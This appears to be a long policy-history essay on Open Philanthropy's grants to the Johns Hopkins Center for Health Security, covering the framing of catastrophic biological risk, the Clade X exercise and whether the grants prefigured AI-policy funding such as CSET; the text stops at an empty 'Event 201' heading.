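# Health-security framing in effective altruist biosecurity grants, and whether it served as a template for AI policy

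## What health security is, and how catastrophic risk differs from it

Health security is the policy field that treats epidemics, natural or deliberate, as threats to detect, contain and prepare for. Its practitioners run disease-surveillance networks and public health laboratories, stock vaccines, and write and rehearse emergency plans. From 2016 a private grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, paid established groups in this field to work on extreme biological risks alongside ordinary outbreak preparedness. Its largest early such grant, in January 2017, went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS), a US think tank. In 2019 Open Philanthropy provided the founding money for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that works on security and artificial intelligence. The two efforts are similar in some respects, which raises the question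 of whether the biosecurity grants served as a template for AI policy.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the main funder linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Effective altruists usually compare causes by how big the problem is, how much others already work on it, and how much extra effort would help. By these criteria, a rare catastrophe that few people study can rank above a common disease that is already widely treated. The funder began work on biosecurity about five years before COVID-19 and has since made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic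 Preparedness*.

### How epidemics became a security matter

"Health security" originally had a broad meaning. In 1994 the United Nations Development Programme named health as one of seven parts of "human security", an idea centred on the safety of individuals. The health part covered every kind of disease and included poverty among the causes. *Health security as a public health concept* (Aldis, 2008) traces how the World Health Organization (WHO) came to use the term more narrowly. In 2001 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution on "global health security" that concerned epidemic alerts and the movement of infectious disease across borders.

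American officials came to health security through bioterrorism. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) recounts that in 1998 President Bill Clinton reportedly read a novel about a biological attack and pressed for better domestic defences, including a stockpile of medical supplies for civilians. The same year, in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (Henderson, 1998), D.A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who had directed WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, argued to doctors that nobody was likely to intercept an attacker, so the first evidence of an attack would be sick people in emergency rooms. Defence therefore depended on surveillance, laboratories and trained epidemiologists, all of which the country also needed against new natural infections. The two sets of needs, he wrote, "are convergent". This is an early version of the shared-systems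 argument, which holds that the systems that contain ordinary outbreaks are largely those needed to prevent catastrophic ones. But Henderson had in mind smallpox or anthrax released in an American city, and extending the argument to a worldwide catastrophe takes a further step.

In autumn 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and members of Congress, and five people died. According to *Responding to Bioterrorism*, a law-journal analysis of the legislative response, the letters that reached congressional office buildings made legislators keenly aware of how poorly prepared the government was. Congress then passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which put "public health security" into the title of a federal law.

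In response to the attacks, health ministers from a group of mostly rich countries formed the Global Health Security Initiative in 2001 to coordinate against chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism. By 2003 they had concluded that preparing for bioterrorism had much in common with preparing for pandemic influenza, and they took on influenza too. Rushton (2011), in *Global Health Security*, treats this widening as typical of a field that expanded its list of threats only to include diseases that already worried Western governments.

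The main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states revised in 2005, with effect from 2007. Governments must notify WHO of any outbreak that might become an international emergency, and a few diseases, among them smallpox and SARS, must always be reported. Each state must also build a minimum capacity for surveillance and response, and WHO may gather information from non-governmental sources when a government stays silent. The regulations don't use the term "global health security". WHO applied it to them later, mainly in its 2007 World Health Report, which defined global public health security as the activities needed to minimise vulnerability to acute health events that endanger people across borders. Aldis pointed out that this definition left out maternal deaths, child survival and nutrition. In January 2008, Brazil objected on WHO's executive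 board that the term had no clear meaning and no consensus behind it.

Scholars disagreed about what had gone wrong. Aldis blamed confusion, citing the first 100 results of an internet search for "health security", which ranged from bioterrorism to household alarm systems. Rushton re-examined the same figures, leaving out the alarm systems and the American arguments about health insurance. Of the remaining 53 results, 46 concerned bioterrorism, cross-border disease or AIDS, and only seven used the phrase in the broad 1994 sense. The numbers better fit Rushton's account, in which people understood the term well enough, but poorer countries objected to what it meant because they were to pay for surveillance that mainly protected richer ones.

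In 2014 the United States and partner governments launched the Global Health Security Agenda, a programme to help countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. According to Raad Fadaak, "health security" had once referred only to the revised regulations, but after the launch it covered a wide field in which many organisations argued over what counts as preparedness. *The oversecuritization of global health* (Wenham, 2019) lists other causes that advocates had presented as matters of health security, including climate change, contraception, Brexit and salty school lunches, and attributes the expansion to the political and financial rewards of the label. *Rethinking Health Security* (2023), a policy paper from ELAC at Oxford, found that the COVID-19 pandemic had left the world still divided over what the concept means and whether it is the best way to reduce pandemic risk.

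### The Center for Health Security before 2016

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) changed as the vocabulary did, and its successive names reflect this. Henderson founded it at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 as a centre for civilian biodefence. According to its *Our History*, it was the first non-governmental organisation to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. Its staff convened experts to write guidance for doctors on the six major bioweapons diseases, started a journal called *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, and lobbied for more federal biodefence funding.

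The centre became known for table-top exercises, in which former officials play out a crisis as if they were in charge. For Dark Winter, in June 2001, it joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies and two other institutes in simulating a smallpox attack on the United States. *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004) reports that the players worked through 13 days of a fictional epidemic and ran into a lack of planning and coordination at both state and federal level. The centre itself describes the exercise as highly influential in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine, but the anthrax letters arrived only months later, so the effect of the exercise is hard to isolate.

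In September 2003 the centre's leaders, Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, announced that they were leaving for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital and insurance group. All four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff went too. CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003) reported that UPMC had approached them unasked and set up what they called a "generous endowment". The leaders also thought the centre had to at least double in size to keep its standing. At UPMC, the centre ran Atlantic Storm in January 2005, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state facing smallpox attacks on several cities at once. The difficulty this time was that each government depended on what the others did.

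The organisation became the Center for Biosecurity in 2003 and the UPMC Center for Health Security in 2013. Its journal became *Health Security*. By early 2017 the centre was back at Johns Hopkins. It had a strong reputation but relied heavily on US government grants and contracts. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) judged that the centre's influence on policy had been strong around the turn of the century but less evident in the years before the report, and attributed this to tight funding, dependence on the government and the government's fading interest in biological threats.

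### The gap between an outbreak and a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of harm large enough to damage civilisation worldwide. A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is one with a biological source, such as an engineered pandemic. Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a death toll of 10% of humanity as a rough indicator of this scale, though he called the threshold guesswork and highly controversial. He was writing as a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to how humanity's distant future turns out, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers on effective altruist principles.

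The threshold of 10% of humanity is now about 800 million deaths. That is some 70,000 times the toll of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the largest on record, which killed about 11,300 people and occupied the world's health agencies for two years. The influenza pandemic of 1918 also falls short, with 50 to 100 million deaths, or 2.5% to 5% of the population at the time. So does COVID-19, with tens of millions of excess deaths. Lewis also excluded antibiotic resistance because humanity lived through most of its history without antibiotics, although one worst-case model estimates 100 million deaths from resistance over 35 years. Of the events he reviewed, only the Black Death killed close to 10% of the world's population.

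The worst pandemics may also differ from smaller ones in their likely causes. In a 2008 survey that 80,000 Hours reproduces, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100, and a 30% chance that an engineered one would. For a billion deaths, the engineered pandemic was the more likely cause, at 10% against 5% for a natural one. For human extinction, the figures were 2% and 0.05%. These are subjective guesses from people whose forecasting nobody had tested, and Lewis advised readers to give them little weight. But if the pattern is even roughly right, it limits the shared-systems argument. Surveillance and stockpiles help against both kinds of pandemic, but a health department has little control over who can design or build a dangerous virus. Lewis also complained that most existing biosecurity spending did not address the ways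 the very worst disasters were likely to arise.

### The quarrel over security money

Public health workers had argued about the security label long before effective altruists took an interest. In 2001 Donald Steinwachs, who chaired health policy at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, worried that Congress would create programmes only for bioterrorism. Most of a $1.5 billion allocation for "rebuilding the public health response system" was in fact for antibiotics and vaccines.

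Sidel and Levy (2004) made the critics' case more fully in *Terrorism "Preparedness"*. Anthrax had killed five Americans, while tobacco had killed more than a million since September 2001. Defenders of the new spending said it had a "dual use", because laboratories and epidemiologists help against any infection. Sidel and Levy agreed that some of it did, but replied that state and federal cuts had weakened health departments far more than the new money had strengthened them, and that preparedness work was taking staff away from jobs where they were needed. They argued that this diversion of attention, together with a shrinking budget, had contributed to Seattle's worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years.

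Their other example was the smallpox vaccination campaign. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer the vaccine to health workers who would be first to respond to an attack. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, the vaccine carried known risks, and Bush said there was no information that an attack was imminent. Health workers understood the goal of the first phase to be about 500,000 vaccinations in 30 days. Clinics started in late January 2003 and soon vaccinated 3,000 to 5,000 people a week. In March, three vaccinated people died of heart attacks. By the end of April clinics were vaccinating a few hundred people a week, and the total never passed 40,000.

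Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, wrote that the smallpox vaccination programme had caused several deaths. Later study does not support this for the heart attacks, which the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reported were no more frequent than chance would predict. The vaccine probably did cause some cases of heart inflammation among soldiers. The Institute of Medicine blamed the campaign's failure largely on secrecy. In surveys in late 2002, most of the hospital staff questioned said they would take the vaccine. Many staff later decided against it because officials never fully explained why they should take it, partly because the officials did not have access to the security assessment behind the policy.

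The defenders could point to how little there had been before. Shortly before the 2001 attacks, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent test e-mails to local health departments and found that only 35% arrived. In January 2002 Bush signed a bill that sent $1.1 billion to states, territories and three large cities, a sum that decades of appeals on health grounds had not produced. Markowitz and Rosner interviewed the officials who spent it. Ohio's health department sometimes rehired laid-off staff by classing their work as bioterrorism preparedness. Virginia created 138 posts, and the deputy commissioner it had hired for bioterrorism soon became responsible for every kind of emergency. A North Dakota official said improvements to public health infrastructure would have been impossible without the federal money.

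Neither side's examples show how common its experience was. *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003) drew on visits to 12 representative American communities and found stronger public health infrastructure, better coordination and only modest diversion of staff, though concern grew as the smallpox campaign went on. Two decades later Sharfstein and Lurie, both former senior health officials, also denied that preparedness funding had directly harmed the rest of public health. They objected that the money came in bursts, with restrictions, while other budgets fell, so a department might own a closet full of expensive communications equipment but lack the staff to trace contacts. The evidence suggests that preparedness funding diverted less from other public health work than critics claimed, but also built less lasting capacity than defenders hoped.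 Money raised in response to a particular threat was mostly spent on what the grant for that threat specified.

### What would show that a model was carried over

In the health-security model, a funder supports a respected mainstream organization, leaves most of its work mainstream, and adds some work on catastrophic risk. If a later AI policy grant looks similar, the funder may have copied the earlier health-security grant or may have arrived at the same approach for unrelated reasons. Three grades of evidence can help distinguish between these explanations.

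The strongest evidence of borrowing would be a grant write-up, memo or statement in which someone who made the decision names the biosecurity grants as a guide to the AI ones, and preferably says which feature was worth copying. A general remark that AI and biology pose similar dangers would not be enough, because people can compare two risks without funding them in the same way.

Overlap in programme officers, advisers or trustees between the two sets of grants is weaker evidence. People who worked on both could have applied lessons from one to the other, but a grantmaker with a small staff will have people in common across its programmes whether or not it reuses a design.

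Resemblance is the weakest evidence, because university-affiliated think tanks funded by multi-year grants were common in Washington before Open Philanthropy existed. It counts for more when the shared feature is unusual, such as an agreed portion of staff time for catastrophic risk at an organisation that mostly does other work. Differences also count, such as the fact that CHS had worked in its field for almost two decades when Open Philanthropy began funding it, whereas CSET had to be built from scratch.

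## 2016–2017: The general grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

Biosecurity attracted Open Philanthropy partly because governments spent heavily on it and private donors spent very little. The US federal government spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012, according to Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, an early survey of the field. No private donor could match that, but a donor could pay people to work out how to spend the government's money better. Open Philanthropy gave this reason for supporting the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which used a first grant in April 2015 to produce 33 recommendations for US policy.

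In a list of suggestions for individual donors, Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to CHS, which still belonged to UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital group. He wrote that think tanks could influence government spending, hold the government to account, and work on long-run or politically controversial questions. He considered CHS the most influential think tank in health security, but he and his colleagues had not examined its record in detail, and their priority in biosecurity was then hiring.

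Jaime Yassif became the programme officer in mid-2016. Open Philanthropy had hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants that year. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the total was just over $21 million, including $16 million for CHS. The first grants were "shovel-ready" ones to organisations that staff already knew, and the team set its priorities more systematically only afterwards. One of its three priorities was to build capacity for independent policy research and advocacy. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $11 million in AI grants that year, half of it to start a centre for technical safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. None of the main AI grants went to a policy think tank.

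### Two gaps

Open Philanthropy awarded the $16 million in January 2017 as a three-year grant. The money was for CHS's general running costs, its existing work on health security and public health preparedness, and a new initiative on pathogens that might cause a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy wanted to fill two gaps. Little recent work in biosecurity dealt explicitly with global catastrophic risks (GCRs), and there was not much independent policy research or advocacy on biosecurity of any kind.

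The word "explicitly" matters in the first gap, because Lempel had described much of CHS's earlier work as aimed at potential GCRs. His examples included its papers on "gain of function" research, which can make viruses such as influenza or SARS spread more easily or cause worse disease. So CHS already studied some of the relevant dangers, but it had not yet defined catastrophes as a separate category with their own projects.

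The second gap concerned the center's sources of funding. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016) lists 15 funders and partners, seven of them US government bodies. CHS was using money from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to help Togo and Benin secure their laboratories, and money from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense, to run a biosecurity dialogue in Southeast Asia. Open Philanthropy thought that relying on such funding meant that senior staff spent much of their time raising funds and administering contracts, that CHS could not always prioritize the projects it thought most important, and that it was less free to be candid about government policy.

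The evidence for that last drawback is thin. Open Philanthropy gave no example of advice that CHS had softened to suit a client. One of the four pieces of past CHS work it picked out as especially valuable was a report on international biosafety norms, which concerned laboratory accidents that might start a pandemic. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had sponsored that project. Government contracts may have taken up too much of the centre's time, but they had not kept it from working on very large risks.

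Open Philanthropy's confidence in CHS came largely from Yassif, who spoke several times with the centre's leaders, read material they supplied and asked other experts for their opinions. Nobody exhaustively reviewed CHS's publications or its effect on policy. Yassif had also been a fellow in CHS's training programme in 2012, as Open Philanthropy disclosed when it funded that programme.

### One third for catastrophes

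CHS planned to devote about one third of its total funding and staff time to GCR projects and about two thirds to general health security and preparedness. Open Philanthropy called this division reasonable because it considered much of the general work relevant to GCRs and necessary for managing them.

It gave two reasons for this. First, many of the systems are the same: disease surveillance, distribution of drugs and vaccines, and emergency deployment of medical teams. Second, a pandemic usually begins as a smaller epidemic, so a country that can stop epidemics early can also stop some catastrophes before they develop. The grant relied on this version of the shared-systems argument. Henderson's version, almost twenty years earlier, had covered bioterrorism and natural disease in American cities, and Open Philanthropy extended it to disasters on a global scale.

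The point about early action is most convincing for a virus that jumps from an animal or escapes from a laboratory. Such an outbreak starts with a few cases in one place, and a competent health department may contain it. Early action would help much less if someone released a pathogen in several cities at once.

The argument also doesn't explain why the figure was two thirds. It gives a funder interested in catastrophes a reason to tolerate general work, but it would support a half or three quarters just as well, and Open Philanthropy offered no calculation. The figure probably depended partly on what CHS, with its established programme and existing clients, was willing to do.

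The stated share seems to have stayed the same. Founders Pledge's *Center for Health Security*, an evaluation for donors written in late 2020, also puts catastrophic biological risks at one third of the centre's work. But Founders Pledge drew on research by Open Philanthropy's staff, so it may have been repeating the planned figure. Measuring the actual share would require records of how CHS staff spent their time.

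### What $16 million bought

Most of the money was unrestricted, so there was no detailed budget. But Open Philanthropy published a rough allocation, which explains why the centre grew by much less than the size of the grant.

| Use | Amount per year | Effect on CHS's total budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time of existing staff, so that they could drop less important projects | about $1.5 million | Replaces income from those projects |
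| Unrestricted money that UPMC used to provide | about $1.3 million | Replaces lost income |
| New staff | $1 million to $1.3 million | Adds to the budget |
| Direct costs of projects | $1.2 million to $1.5 million | Adds to the budget |
| Total | $5 million to $5.6 million | Adds $2.2 million to $2.8 million |

The grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, as much as CHS's entire previous budget. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise only to about $8 million, because more than half of the grant replaced other income. CHS had lost its unrestricted funding from UPMC when it moved to Johns Hopkins, and $1.3 million a year of the grant replaced part of that funding. The $1.5 million for staff time let existing staff turn down work they thought less useful, and presumably the fees that came with it. That left about $2.5 million a year for new staff and projects, close to the $2.7 million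 by which the budget was expected to grow.

One third of $8 million a year is also about $2.7 million, or $8 million over the life of the grant. The other two thirds come to $5.3 million a year, equal to CHS's entire budget before the grant. On these figures, CHS could start a programme on catastrophic risk without cutting its ordinary work, which helps explain why a long-established centre would agree to the plan. A sum equal to half the grant went to GCRs, and the rest supported work that served the funder's main aim only to the extent that the shared-systems argument held.

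These were forecasts, but CHS did expand. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) gives a 26% increase in staff.

The effect on independence is harder to judge. The grant supplied about two thirds of the new budget, so CHS now depended heavily on a single private donor. In the list of suggestions in which Lempel recommended CHS, his colleague Alexander Berger discussed a planned grant of $1 million a year to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would prefer not to give so much that the think tank might come to rely on it. Open Philanthropy did not include such reliance among the risks it listed for the CHS grant.

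CHS also kept its government clients. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) lists nine US government bodies among its sponsors and funders, two more than in the year before the grant. The lists omit amounts, so the government's share of the budget may still have fallen substantially.

### The funder's reservations

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the main difference between the two organisations was that CHS gave GCRs a lower priority. CHS might therefore choose projects that Open Philanthropy would not have chosen. Open Philanthropy was "not particularly concerned", because it planned to discuss the options with CHS and offer feedback on how to rank them. That plan is in tension with the grant's aim of letting CHS independently pursue the projects it considered most important. Open Philanthropy provided two thirds of CHS's budget, so its opinions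 had influence even if it never insisted on them.

Another of Open Philanthropy's reservations, stated in one sentence without explanation, was that some work on GCRs might be controversial. Claire Zabel, a programme officer who spent about half her time on biosecurity, later described one source of unease in *Open Philanthropy Project Update on Biosecurity* (Zabel 2018). Many people in the field had become interested in catastrophic risk, she said, but others feared that speculative concerns would draw money and attention away from people who were suffering now. She thought this worry was reasonable. Public health critics had made much the same argument about bioterrorism funding after 2001, although that funding addressed a kind of attack that had already happened.

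CHS announced the grant in its own vocabulary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) refers to health security, preparedness and "the most serious global biological risks", and uses the phrase "global catastrophic risks" only when describing the funder. Each organisation was probably writing for its usual readers rather than concealing anything, since Open Philanthropy published its full reasoning in the same month, including the remark about CHS's priorities, and CHS staff had reviewed the text beforehand.

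### Zabel's account of the field

A year earlier, Zabel had described the funder's view of biosecurity at greater length to an audience of effective altruists. In *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, Zabel (2017) said that most discussion in the field concerned much smaller risks than the ones that worried Open Philanthropy, and that talk of events with more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo" until very recently. She blamed this partly on a long shortage of funding, which made researchers want their work to look relevant. The easiest way to do that was to study the small outbreaks and attacks that happen more often. She also said that many people had left the field and that young people found it hard to enter.

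Open Philanthropy was thinking about disasters that might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Zabel said that Ebola and Zika were tragic, but that the evidence did not suggest they had a realistic chance of bringing down civilisation. In their 2016 annual report, CHS's directors had called Zika probably the dominant new health-security issue. Both judgements can be right, since the directors were describing what governments needed help with that year.

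Zabel ranked deliberate attacks as the largest source of catastrophic risk, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural pandemics. She argued that no natural disease had come close to destroying civilisation in recent times, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species to extinction. Modern medicine also gives people better defences than their ancestors had, but travel now spreads disease around the globe and economies are more interdependent. She conceded that large biological attacks had hardly any precedent either, so her ranking relied on trends in biotechnology, particularly gene editing and the falling price of made-to-order DNA. She called all of this preliminary, and she compared the field with AI mainly to show how the two differ.

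A member of the audience then asked how similar small and large biological risks are, and whether the same countermeasures work against both. Zabel replied that the large ones look "pretty different", mostly because someone will have engineered them to be destructive. Nobody is likely to have a response ready, and they could overwhelm hospitals even in rich countries. Zabel called it "somewhat of an open question" whether efforts against small risks help with large ones. Persuading the government to take biosecurity seriously might help equally with both, but a countermeasure designed for a particular extreme threat would probably help little in an ordinary outbreak.

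This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the grant. Early in 2017, Open Philanthropy justified two thirds of CHS's work by its relevance to catastrophe. In a talk the same year, one of its staff members treated the extent of that relevance as an open question. She also said that Open Philanthropy had not been focusing on preventing smaller risks, although this made up most of the work at CHS, its biggest biosecurity grantee.

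The two positions are compatible if the shared-systems argument claims only that surveillance is necessary. A country with poor surveillance will notice an engineered virus late, but good surveillance may still be far from enough. That claim does not show that general preparedness is a good use of money meant for GCRs. Governments already have reasons to pay for systems that help in ordinary outbreaks, so a private donor may achieve more by paying for measures that only a catastrophe would require. By 2018 Zabel was recommending roughly this. She said that the relevance of existing biosecurity work to catastrophic risk varied with the type of work, and that measures useful only in the worst case might be neglected because most people in the field were busy with everyday problems.

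A better defence of the two-thirds share might be that it protected the reputation that made CHS worth funding. Lempel had valued the centre because other specialists respected it and sought its expertise, and it had earned that position through mainstream work. Open Philanthropy also praised CHS's reputation, but did not use it to justify the split.

### Later grants

Open Philanthropy had been paying for CHS's training programme since October 2016, when it gave $2.7 million over three years to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. The programme takes about 28 fellows a year, mostly early in their careers, and introduces them to senior experts and to parts of the field outside their own. The Department of Defense had funded it for five years but did not plan to renew, for reasons unrelated to the programme's quality. Open Philanthropy expected the shortage of experts to limit how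 fast biosecurity could grow, and hoped that better-qualified people would eventually reach senior posts in government.

In September 2019 CHS received a second three-year general grant, which also covered the fellowship. The amount differs between records because the funder revised it. Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019) lists $19.5 million, Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security* (2019) lists $19.9 million after a December 2021 update, and Open Philanthropy's final version, dated July 2022, lists $20.2 million. The final amount works out to $6.7 million a year, slightly more than the $6.2 million a year that the 2017 grant and the fellowship grant had provided together. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $10 million for another three years, half the previous annual rate.

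Neither later write-up specifies a split between catastrophic and general work. The 2019 one still mentions "other work related to CHS's mission", whereas the 2023 one mentions only biosecurity and reducing catastrophic risks from pandemics. Both are a few sentences long, so the different wording is weak evidence that the requirements on CHS changed.

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy also gave $1.86 million to start master's and doctoral programmes on major biological risks, and in September 2022 it added $3.9 million for the doctoral programme. The Health Security Scholars programme, for people starting careers in health security policy, received $381,220 in 2023 and $86,981 in 2024. Open Philanthropy had also given $127,600 in 2018 for a fellowship and a panel at a conference on synthetic biology. The nine grants total $55.3 million, of which the three general ones account for $46.2 million,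 or about 84%.

Open Philanthropy also gave flexible support to another health-security group. Its *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) records a general grant of $3.5 million over three years to a centre with four experts and a few support staff. CSET opened at the same university two years later, but the shared location alone doesn't show that the two centres are connected.

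### The five parts of the model

The health-security model, as the 2017 grant established it, has these parts:

1. The funder chooses a host that officials and specialists already respect.
2. Most of the host's work stays mainstream. At CHS the planned share was two thirds.
3. Shared systems link the mainstream work to the catastrophic-risk work, so the funder can count ordinary preparedness as a contribution to both.
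4. The money is flexible and lasts for several years, which makes the host less dependent on government contracts.
5. The funder also pays for communications and talent. CHS planned to hire a communications director and someone to run its website, and the fellowship trained people for government.

Several of these features were already common in the funder's grants in unrelated fields. Berger planned a three-year unrestricted grant to the Center for Global Development, arguing that it was the leading US think tank on its subject, had less unrestricted money than it wanted and employed very small communications and policy teams. An AI grant that combined a respected host, flexible money and a communications budget could therefore have come from the same general habits rather than from the biosecurity example. Supporting mostly mainstream work, and justifying it by shared systems, is more specific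 to the CHS grant.

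## 2017–2019: Catastrophic biological risk enters health-security research, exercises and training

In July 2017, six months after Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant, CHS announced the first working definition of a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR). The definition appeared in the centre's own journal, *Health Security*, alongside responses CHS had invited from other experts. Over the next two years, CHS and its partners used the idea in exercises for officials and in a ranking of countries. Open Philanthropy paid for much of this work.

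### Defining the worst case

Monica Schoch-Spana and her colleagues at CHS wrote the definition, which covers outbreaks that begin naturally, accidentally or deliberately. *For the Good of the Globe*, a later article on the moral duties of states, quotes its central description of a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and the private sector together cannot control.

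Under the CHS definition, whether a virus counts as a catastrophic risk depends partly on the virus and partly on the laboratories, vaccines and emergency plans available to control it when it arrives. Better preparedness would therefore make some pathogens less than catastrophic, and a health official could read the definition as a description of familiar work on a larger scale. The definition covers only "extraordinary" and "widespread" disasters, but CHS did not specify a death toll. It listed great suffering and lasting damage to governments, economies and social stability among the consequences, and did not mention human extinction or future generations.

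Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in the same issue, was more explicit. They sorted biological threats into six overlapping categories, starting with small incidents such as biocrimes. They defined a global catastrophe as roughly 100 million deaths and reserved "existential risk" for human extinction. They warned that the historical data were sparse and sometimes controversial, but argued that reducing extinction risk could still be more cost-effective than reducing smaller risks. This reasoning supports treating the worst events separately. Under the shared-systems argument, those events are the extreme end of what ordinary work covers. Snyder-Beattie later joined Open Philanthropy and handled its 2019 renewal of the CHS grant.

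In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues at Stanford University discussed how to define the term. In their summary, they called the CHS definition "encompassing" because it allows for diverse sources of risk and several ways of doing damage. That breadth may help a new term win supporters, but it makes it hard to tell what the term excludes. For instance, *For the Good of the Globe* counts extreme drug resistance across many pathogens as a possible GCBR, while Gregory Lewis left antibiotic resistance out of his guide for 80,000 Hours. Besides the CHS paper, Palmer and colleagues cited two works from the literature on humanity's long-term future, one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the other a post by Nick Beckstead on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

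Jaime Yassif, the Open Philanthropy officer who had investigated the CHS grant, contributed a commentary arguing for action, called *Reducing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Open Philanthropy (2016) had also recommended $643,415 for Palmer's work on governing biotechnology. The funder was thus supporting both the people who defined the category and one of those who commented on it. Because of these ties, the writers' shared interest in the subject is poor evidence that the wider field had accepted the category, though the ties do not make their reasoning wrong.

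There is good evidence that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) deliberately adapted the idea of global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) for people outside the small group that already held it. CHS's *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, a summary of a research project from 2017–18, describes GCBRs as a concern among "a discrete set of scientists and organizations", mainly in Europe and the United States. Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) turned the project into a guide to issuing a "call to action", also titled *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*. Its first part covers defining the risks and persuading other people that they are a problem.

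The wording became more extreme over time. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which CHS helped produce, defined GCBRs as risks that could undermine civilisation's "long-term potential", a phrase close to Bostrom's account of existential risk. By then Yassif had left Open Philanthropy for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) refers to civilisation's "long-term survival" and concentrates on dissuading states from developing biological weapons, which health departments have little part in.

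### Clade X

CHS had used table-top exercises since Dark Winter in 2001, so they were an obvious way to present officials with a catastrophic scenario. It held Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Ten players acted as US government leaders at a series of meetings convened by the National Security Council. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*, Julie Gerberding played the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a post she had held from 2002 to 2009. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the majority leader. Tara O'Toole, who had led CHS when it moved to Pittsburgh, played the secretary of homeland security. Nearly 150 invited guests watched in person.

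The scenario in the Clade X exercise begins with a new respiratory disease in Germany and Venezuela. Scientists identify a strain of human parainfluenza virus that contains genetic elements of Nipah, a much deadlier virus. A fringe group that wants to reduce the human population then claims responsibility, and the authorities confirm that its scientists engineered the strain. There is no vaccine. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) puts the toll after a year at 150 million deaths, 15 million of them in the United States.

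That is about 2% of the world's population. It exceeds Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold of 100 million deaths, but not the 10% of humanity that Lewis suggested. Several newspapers reported 900 million deaths, probably because they included deaths after the first year. That figure would exceed both thresholds.

At the end, CHS presented six goals for the United States:

1. Develop the ability to make vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months.
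2. Pioneer a strong and lasting global health security system.
3. Build a public health system that can manage a pandemic.
4. Plan how to use all the country's health-care resources in a catastrophe.
5. Adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks.
6. Prepare national security agencies to prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease emergencies.

Only the fifth recommendation is mainly about where an engineered virus might come from. The first matters most for an unfamiliar pathogen, although a faster vaccine would help in many natural outbreaks too. The other four are largely established health-security work. An official could accept nearly all of CHS's advice without believing that anyone would try to kill a large part of humanity.

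That made the exercise easy to reuse. In the following months the Clade X team presented it to the CDC, to congressional staff and at the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The session for congressional staff, in July 2018, was a rerun that CHS held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and two global health organisations, again with Open Philanthropy's support. NTI billed it as "A Global Health Security Simulation" and argued that outbreaks of any origin can kill millions and cost billions. *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes another rerun, for the center's commission on American health security. The players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials. The exercise reached people with power over budgets, at least some of whom heard it presented as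 a case for health security in general.

### Event 201

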